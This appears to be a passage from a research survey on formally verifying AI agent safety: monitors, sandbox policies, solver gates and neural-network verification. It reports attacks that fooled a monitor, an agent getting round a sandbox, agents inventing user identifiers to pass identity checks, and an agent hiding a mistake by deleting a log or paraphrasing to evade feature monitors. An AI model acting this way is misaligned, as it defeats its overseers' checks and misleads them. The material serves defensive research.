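More specific rules did better when the records contained the necessary information. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about payments with one that flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. However, an attacker could influence the records this rule relied on, and planted text could make a new payee look familiar in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to count only data returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the planted text from working in every case tested, and the numbers of detected attacks and false alarms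 stayed the same.

They also couldn't test rules with time limits, such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old", because none of the attack collections records times. Instead, they demonstrated these rules on logs they had written themselves. Approvals are easier to find in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which agents ask before they change anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user explicitly gives permission before a change. But τ-bench doesn't label any runs as attacks, so nobody can use it as it stands to measure attack detection.

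### Tether: proofs about a policy for any command

It is hard to tell what a two-hundred-line script will do from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any network request until it has checked that the policy allows it. Tether keeps the changes if the policy allows everything the command did, and discards them otherwise.

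The policy is stateful, so its decisions depend on earlier actions. Each file has a confidentiality label: public, internal, sensitive or secret. For example, an agent may be allowed to upload a public status report to a website. If it then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive too, and Tether blocks the same upload command it allowed before. When Tether can't determine which data a program wrote to a file, it treats the output as depending on every file the program had read.

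The policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that it maintains seven invariants, statements that remain true throughout any sequence of allowed actions. One is that secret data never reaches the text the agent's model works with. Let T be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. The core of the invariant is

T ≤ sensitive.

When the agent reads a file with label L, T becomes the higher of T and L. The policy allows the read only if L ≤ sensitive, so T stays within the limit. The same reasoning applies to data received from the network, and no other action changes T. Other invariants protect system files, prevent sensitive data from reaching outside hosts, and stop the agent from gaining administrator rights after it reads untrusted data.

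All these proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so the trusted base includes the program that infers these actions from the command's behaviour. Sistla and colleagues tested this program with randomly generated file operations, then had an AI agent try to get round the whole system in ten tasks. The agent's success rate was 40% against the first version and zero against the third. One gap they fixed involved hard links, which give the same file more than one name. These are similar to the folder links missing from the world model in the deletion example.

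The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. It compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in the coding tool Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
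| Tether | 344 of 344 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. Of the other runs that could be replayed, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena would require understanding content, for instance to recognise a malicious change in a file that the agent may edit. A further 36.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena used background processes or databases. Tether can intercept these operations only by blocking them or asking the user, and its false-alarm rate does not include the harmless work this would interrupt.

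Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs, with help from a language model, until it met the invariants without blocking too much harmless work. They set the labels for each task from the description of the user's task, without using the attacker's. Even so, the result doesn't show how the policy would perform on unfamiliar systems.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and many users would want a warning about those. Another 17 were for commands, such as broad searches, that happened to open secret files. If attacks were rare, say one run in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would mean about 47 harmless runs blocked for every attack stopped. Tether also slows the agent down, although Sistla and colleagues expect a faster tracing tool to reduce the delay.

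### A solver check on every action

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present Executable Proof-Constrained Action, a method that runs a solver each time an agent proposes an action. The agent describes the action in a fixed format, a program translates the description into a formula, and the solver, Z3, checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules. Despite its name, the method does not rely on a proof from the agent.

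In their first test, an agent could make transfers up to a daily limit of 500, and needed a privilege level of at least 10 to change the limit. With o for the total sent, ℓ for the limit and p for the agent's privilege level, the rules were

o ≤ ℓ, and if ℓ ≠ 500 then p ≥ 10.

The agent started with o = 0 and p = 1. If it has sent 300 and asks to send another 250, the total would be 550. This violates o ≤ 500, so the gate blocks the request.

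With agents based on five different models, the gate blocked every harmful sequence and allowed every ordinary one. A sixth model produced no valid runs. A conventional access-control system that judged each request separately was right 50% of the time for four of the five models. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time. The second test was a single twelve-round case in which five rules prevented an agent from taking confidential data out of a simulated company network.

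A perfect score was almost inevitable in the transfer test because the gate enforced the same rules that defined which transfers were harmful. Wu and colleagues present both scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence.

They also report an average of 0.44 milliseconds per check, but this covers only the solver's time. It excludes the time needed for the model to write its request, for translation into a formula, and for any further attempts after a refusal. The 15 seconds they report for the language-model judge includes writing its answer, so the comparison is uneven. The formulas were also tiny, with three quantities and two rules, so the figure would not apply to a check on a long script.

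This check can also be weaker than the proof a token requires. In the earlier example of a 1,060-euro payment, the unknown fee could take the total over the 2,000-euro limit. A solver that only checks whether the payment is consistent with that limit can assume a 1% fee and accept. To prove safety, the solver must instead search for any possible outcome that breaks the limit, and the gate accepts the payment only if there is none. Wu and colleagues' model gives each action exactly one outcome, so the two searches lead to the same decisions in their tests.

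### After the gate refuses

Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested whether agents could still complete airline and retail tasks in τ-bench when checks blocked their unsafe actions. The checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and successfully. At best, agents recovered from a blocked action 21% of the time, and in complex retail tasks they almost never did. The checks also made conversations longer and used more computing power.

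The agents that completed tasks unsafely often invented user identifiers to pass a required identity check. A gate can prevent this only if it gets the identifier from a source the agent does not control, just as a separate component reads the file's details in the deletion example.

Sah used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and stronger ones might recover more often. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of agent safety, describes the gap between blocked actions and safely completed tasks as the most consequential finding in this literature, but notes that it rests on Sah's study alone. The review gives seven of the nine main claims it assesses the lowest grade of certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in narrow domains. Replayed runs, such as those used to test Tether, cannot provide the missing evidence about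 recovery because the agent never gets to respond to a refusal.

### Whether agents could find the proofs

None of these experiments measured how often an agent can prove that its own next action is safe, which is the step a proof-of-alignment token depends on. Where language models wrote policies or proofs, they did so before the agent started work. A language model wrote the Lean proofs of Tether's seven invariants, but Sistla and colleagues do not give a success rate. VeriGuard's model can revise a policy after each failed proof, and developers can simplify the policy or call in an expert if no proof succeeds. An agent that needs a token, by contrast, has to find its proof before the state changes.

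High scores on mathematics benchmarks don't show how well an agent would handle proof obligations at a gate. The benchmarks usually ask for proofs of statements already known to be true. An obligation at a gate may be false, as it is for the payment of 1,060 euros, so an agent that has searched for a minute without finding a proof can't tell whether to continue or give up.

Proofs about software also tend to require different work from proofs in mathematics. Suppose the clean-up script builds a list of file names in a loop and then deletes those files. To prove that it deletes nothing outside /scratch, the agent has to find a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "every name on the list so far refers to a file in /scratch", and then check every branch of the code against it. A mathematical prover can draw on a large library of existing theorems, but no one will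 have proved anything about a script the agent just wrote. The proof also depends on the gate's own definitions of files, links and deletion, which may be unlike anything in the prover's training.

A task may need many such proofs. If an agent had a 95% chance of finding each one in time, independently of the others, its chance of completing a task of twenty actions would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that each action needs one proof and that a single failure ends the task.

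An AI prover's success rate on a benchmark that fixes the program in advance could understate how often an agent would find some provable way to do its work, because the agent can replace a script that it can't prove safe. Some proof obligations, such as a payment limit, are also much easier than competition mathematics.

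## Proving properties of trained neural networks

An agent that has to prove each action safe needs a new proof for every request. Developers could instead prove a property of the agent's trained network once and rely on it for many decisions. Suppose a network steers a drone, and developers have proved that it never outputs a dive command for a certain range of sensor readings. The gate then only has to check that the current readings fall within that range.

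A trained network computes a function f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. To verify it, people choose a set X of inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs, and then prove that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If they can prove that none exists, the property holds. The property researchers study most is local robustness. Here X contains every input within distance ε of an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and ψ requires the network to classify them all as cats.

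### Bounds and splits

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A very small network of this kind is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ can be anything between 0 and 1. At most one of the two terms is positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its maximum is 1.

Interval bound propagation is the method that bounds y with the least computation. It calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but twice the true maximum, because the method ignores the fact that the two differences cannot both be 1. In a deep network, such errors grow from layer to layer.

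Splitting the proof into two cases, based on which input is larger, fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, so the second ReLU is 0 and y ≤ 1. The case x₂ ≥ x₁ is the same with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 always holds.

Linear relaxation is a more precise method than intervals because it keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

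ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, and

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so this proof doesn't need a split. The widely used method CROWN works this way, and its successor α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

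Linear relaxation is not always enough. Write z for x₁ − x₂ and consider

t = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − ½).

As z goes from −1 to 1, t stays at 0 until z = 0, rises to ½ at z = ½ and then falls back to 0. The second ReLU is subtracted, so an upper bound on t needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. Lines of the form λ(z − ½), with λ between 0 and 1, stay below the second ReLU, and the best choice, λ = ¼, gives t ≤ ¾. A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting at z = 0. If z ≤ 0, both ReLUs are 0 and so is t. If z ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals z, and choosing λ = ½ gives t ≤ z − (z − ½) = ½.

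Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole set X. If they do not settle the question, it splits X in two, for example by the sign of a ReLU's input, and calculates new bounds for each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. Bounds alone are sound but not complete, but with enough splits, branch and bound can in principle settle any such question about a ReLU network.

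### Why the number of splits can explode

The summed outputs of k separate copies of the first network have a true maximum of k, but interval bounds give 2k. Each split lowers the bound by 1, so a verifier that uses only intervals has to split all k pairs in every branch. This produces 2ᵏ cases, which is over a billion for 30 pairs.

Linear relaxation avoids the problem in this artificial example, but no known method avoids it in every network. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

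A network can represent such a puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network can also compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, to rule out values in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

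A gate that requires certificates also faces the problem that a certificate that a property holds may be very long. A counterexample is a short certificate that a property fails, because anyone can run the network on that input. No known proof system gives a comparably short certificate for every property that holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and each output corresponds to one possible piece of advice. One property they checked is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

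*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how the Reluplex solver kept the number of cases down by delaying splits on ReLUs instead of listing all the combinations at the start. This let it verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but some checks on ACAS Xu took days and others did not finish.

### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

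The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What should hold | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
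| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a region of flight states | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter an image's class | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | As above | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | As above | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
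| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | As above | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter an image's class | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16 but left more than a third of the properties of the vision transformers unresolved, although VGGNet16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the cases that a simple method could prove.

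Some of the most useful properties in the competition concern small controllers. The cersyve benchmark combines a controller with a model of the machine it operates, and the task is to prove or refute that a machine that starts in a safe state always stays in one. A drone's safety boundary requires this guarantee, which covers every state in the model, not just the states near a few examples. α,β-CROWN proved the property in six of the twelve cases and refuted it in the other six. But the networks had no more than 4,000 parameters, and each machine's state consisted of two to six numbers.

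Tools in the competition can get credit for claiming that a property holds without providing a proof that anyone else can check. SobolBox, for example, looks for extreme outputs by sampling and reports that a property holds if none of the extremes violates it. Its developers acknowledge that this is unsound, but the tool still got credit for 204 such verdicts. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hard-to-find counterexamples. ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties of the vision transformers, but that benchmark has almost no cases with known counterexamples, so it could not be used to detect false claims. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

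If a gate relied on these answers, its users would have to trust the whole verifier, as they would the solver in Meijer's design. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 questions settled and no penalties. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model, so relying on it would mean trusting code that an AI system wrote. Ladner and colleagues name separately checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

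### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which represent each word as a list of numbers and use components called attention heads to combine information from different words. A head gives each word a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. Each score is the product of a query from the word the head is processing and a key from the word it is scoring.

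The product of a query and a key is hard to bound if both words can vary. Suppose the query q and the key k are single numbers between −1 and 1. Interval bounds place qk between −1 and 1, but if the inputs force k to equal q, the product is a square and can't be negative. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding a single head's worst case is NP-hard even with two words, if the numbers that represent them can vary independently within fixed ranges. Once the scores can move by more than a certain amount, even approximating the worst case is intractable. An efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case if the query is fixed, or if each word can only change to a word from a fixed list.

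Ataei also developed a method whose error shrinks with the square of the size of the permitted changes, so halving the changes reduces the error to about a quarter. Its bounds were tighter than CROWN's on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each bound covers only one head, so a proof about the whole model would have to combine them across twelve layers, along with bounds for all the other components.

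*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to certify GPT-2's next word for the whole 124-million-parameter model. The method estimates how far the outputs can move when the numbers that represent the input change slightly, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and tests found no false certificates for GPT-2 or for a smaller model called BERT-tiny. Those tests are the basis for the factor of 2, so the certificates are not proofs.

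*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds an input set from synonyms instead of using a small ball. For each word, it takes the smallest convex region that contains the representations of all the word's synonyms, and it combines these regions for the whole sentence. If each of ten words has five alternatives, a single set covers nearly ten million sentences. But verifiers can't yet carry such a set through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff reconstruct it at each layer from sampled inputs. The property that synonyms leave the model's next word unchanged may also be false. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the next word changed in 21% of cases.

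All these networks are tiny compared with the largest language models. Kimi K2, an openly available model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Memory alone would be a serious obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network whose main layer takes up about 4 gigabytes, and they needed nearly 27 gigabytes to calculate its bounds. At the same precision, a trillion parameters would take up 4,000 gigabytes before any bounds were calculated.

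Several processors can share the verification work, but this may make the bounds less precise. One of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's methods falls back on intervals for some calculations, which shifted a bound by 792 in a six-layer test network. Their other method gives the same bounds as a single processor but reduces peak memory by only 34–39%.

Longer answers are also harder to verify, because a language model uses each word it produces as input for the next. If inputs in the set can lead to two different first words, the verifier has to follow both. With two possible words at each of 100 positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers.

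### Choosing a property to prove

A faster verifier would still need an input set and an output condition. For the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, the input set might contain every possible prompt. A maximum prompt length makes this set finite, so the undecidability results do not rule out a proof. But the set is far too large to search and has no simple shape that a verifier could use. A narrower set, such as "all requests for help with a weapon", has no formal description.

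The output condition is a bigger problem. Verifiers work with conditions such as "the score for cat is higher than the score for dog", but whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on what somebody does with it. The same instructions for disabling an alarm could help an electrician or a burglar, so no condition on the text alone can separate the two cases.

Developers could define "harmful" as whatever a second network classifies as harmful, then verify both networks together. In a similar competition benchmark called cGAN, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate stays close to the request. If the second network estimates distances incorrectly, the proof can be valid even though the pictures are wrong. A proof that a language model never triggers a harm detector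 would have the same weakness, and attackers would have a strong incentive to find the detector's mistakes.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to testing a safety property of a chatbot. It uses two collections of sentences, one about whether the user is talking to a machine and one about medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons sorts it into one of two classes. For each sentence, the designers generated reworded versions and drew a box around them in the 30-dimensional space. The verifier tries to prove that the small network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

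Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings outside the box. It also covers only how questions are classified and doesn't restrict the chatbot's answers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to even this limited property for 61% of the boxes, although the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Some of these counterexamples may not match any real sentence, because a box also contains all the points between the rewordings.

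The alternative is to prove a property only for a small ball around one input, but such a proof may cover very little. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for cameras on indoor robots, a typical property allows the camera to move by a hundred-thousandth of a metre, about a tenth of the width of a human hair. For language models, a ball with a radius of 0.002 is unlikely to contain the representation of any other ordinary word.

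An agent's inputs vary far more than this. A prompt injection, for example, can add a whole paragraph of instructions to an email. The new text differs in length and meaning, so it lies outside any small ball around the original. Larger balls would not solve the problem, because they also contain inputs that ought to change the decision, such as an instruction in which two added words turn "delete" into "do not delete".

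Local robustness also does not imply that a decision is right. If an agent has chosen to delete the wrong file, a robustness proof shows that it would make the same mistake for every similar input. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are physical quantities, and engineers can specify which advice is unacceptable across a whole region of flight states. Engineers could write similar properties for agents that control machines through a few sensors, but nobody has found a comparable way to describe everything an agent might read in an email.

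### Rounding errors

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so the network that runs is slightly different from the one in the proof. Consider

y = ReLU((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216).

Suppose a program computes y by adding 16,777,216 to x and then subtracting 16,777,216. Over the real numbers, y = x for every x between 0 and 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding x changes nothing and y is always 0. A valid proof over the real numbers that y ≥ ½ whenever x ≥ ½ would therefore not hold for the running program. The order of operations also matters, because the program would give the correct answer if it subtracted the two large numbers first and then added x.

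The error is usually smaller than in this example, but small errors matter when an output is close to the limit, and an attacker can look for inputs where this happens. The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of such cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property over the real numbers while another submitted an acceptable counterexample to it.

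In 2026, the organisers required each counterexample's inputs to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and ran them through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline answers may still depend on the software that runs the network.

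Verifiers round numbers as well. *Reluplex* lists floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computers, among the details crucial to its performance. A verifier can remain sound by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say their verifier, which came third, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

A certificate for a real network would also have to account for rounding. It could specify the exact number format and order of operations, and the gate would have to confirm that the running system used them. Alternatively, the proof could leave a margin for rounding error. If rounding can move an output by at most 0.01 and the limit is 5, it is enough to prove that the output without rounding stays below 4.99. For a large network, this still requires a proof of the 0.01 bound.

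### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it only requires running them. The system adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than ½. The system's answer then stays the same for any change to the input that is shorter than

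R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

The formula is a theorem, but p has to be estimated from a sample, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. People can choose that probability in advance, for example one in a thousand, and lower it by taking more samples. The certificate applies only to the majority answer, so the agent has to run its network many times for every decision, and the noise tends to make the answers less accurate. Ataei therefore treats randomised smoothing as a different kind of guarantee from a proof that covers every input. The certificate also covers only a ball around one input, so for emails and web pages it has the same limitations as an exact proof of local robustness.

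Another kind of statistical certificate puts an upper bound on how often a model causes harm. If a model gives 3,000 independent answers and none is harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. An agent making a million similar decisions could still cause up to about a thousand harmful results.

Showing that harm is much rarer takes many more samples, or a method that concentrates on the unlikely cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such a method and notes that techniques from control engineering are hard to adapt to language models. Such a bound assumes that future prompts resemble those in the sample, but an attacker can send the same rare prompt every time. Somebody also still has to decide which answers count as harmful.

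### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Ordinary training penalises wrong answers on the training examples. In certified training, the penalty also depends on calculated bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs near each example, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight.

Training networks this way makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. Colour values run from 0 to 255. "Certified" means that the network is right and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters its answer.

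| Network | Permitted change to each colour value | Correct | Correct and certified | Unsettled after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With changes of up to 8, which people would barely notice, the better of the two networks has a certificate for little more than a third of the pictures. Larger networks may not help. The wider network classified slightly more pictures correctly, but with changes of up to 2, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on it more than twice as often, so fewer of the correct answers had a proof.

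## Whether a proof can reach the agent's reasoning

A proof about an action's effects cannot distinguish an agent that deletes run7.log to tidy the disk from one that deletes it to hide a mistake. To certify the reasoning behind the decision, someone would have to define concealment in terms of the internal states of the agent's neural network, identify those states correctly, and prove that the network conceals nothing on any input it might receive.

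### What the proof would have to state

Suppose researchers have found a component m of the network's internal state that represents "this file records my mistake". Write h for the state in which the network chooses an action, h₋ₘ for the same state with m removed, and f for the function that turns a state into an action. A rule against concealment could then be:

for every h in H, if f(h) = delete, then f(h₋ₘ) = delete,

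where H contains every state the network can reach. Under this rule, the agent may delete a file only if it would have done so without noticing the mistake. An honest agent that keeps the file because it records a mistake also obeys the rule.

The formula is precise, but its usefulness depends on the choice of m. If the network stores the same information in a second place, removing m changes nothing, so the agent can hide its mistake and still satisfy the rule. Removing m may also put the network in a state that never occurs when it runs normally, and its response to that state may mean little. Other kinds of deception need other definitions. A rule against lying, for instance, would need one component for what the agent believes and another for what it expects the reader to believe.

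### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

The closest experiments prove something much simpler, how often a small network gives the right answer. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement, and in these networks the algorithm was simple. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output.

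Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this form. The other is a record of that calculation for one network's weights. A mistaken explanation of the network can therefore make the bound low but not false, so a gate would not have to trust whoever interpreted the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations, since a better one gives a higher bound for less work.

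The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the network's structure. To show that the network handles the sequence 5, 20, 41, 12, this proof only has to check simpler sequences that contain 41, end in 12 and include at most one other number from the list. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with rough approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

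Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of them. "Unexplained dimensions" is how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
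| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| A cruder approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

Like interval bounds, the short proofs are weak because they use the worst case for each part separately, even when those cases cannot occur together. When two parts depend on the same quantity, the averaging trick reduces this weakness by moving most of that dependence into one of them before calculating the bounds.

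Errors without a known pattern are harder to deal with. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors do not build up from layer to layer.

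Even the 95.3% bound allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 inputs. A bound on average accuracy doesn't prove that any particular answer is correct, so a gate would also need a way to identify which inputs the proof covers. The task was also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest.

### Larger networks and less reliable explanations

Later work on networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, obtained a tighter bound from a more detailed explanation without a longer proof, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). But people still had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers of the first as a combination of features. If the description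 of one layer is wrong by at most ε, the description of the next is wrong by at most

Kε + d,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference and d is the new error that the features introduce. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to about 10 even if d were always 0.

The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gave informative bounds for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model. Part of d comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% and barely reduced the accuracy of the crosscoder's description, but the errors were still too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

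It is also unclear whether the features describe the model at all. Researchers usually get them from a replacement network that imitates part of the model. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording a sentence. In one replacement network for GPT-2, the layer with the least overlap had the equivalent of eight or nine shared features after a single synonym swap, and about two after a full paraphrase. For Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the corresponding figures were about 15 and 10. In their example, an auditor sees features about growing a pathogen for the original sentence, but about workplace culture for the paraphrase.

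Stability alone does not show whether the replacement is accurate. Features can change because the model itself processes the two sentences differently, and a replacement that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the difference between each replacement's output and the activity it imitates, over a set of rewordings. In GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger real differences there, so the growth was not just a result of loose bounds.

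Training a replacement to be easier to verify lowered the proved bound at one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest under every rewording in the set. If the feature m in the rule against concealment were one of the others, an agent might make m disappear just by paraphrasing its own notes.

### Estimates in place of proofs

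A hundred independent errors of 0.1 in either direction can add up to 10, but their total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule that out. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, study a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and an argument π, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). They propose that such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors:

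G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

If the argument π gave a reason to think the estimate was too low, the estimator G should already have raised it. "Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators" also shows barriers to building an accurate estimator for two problems.

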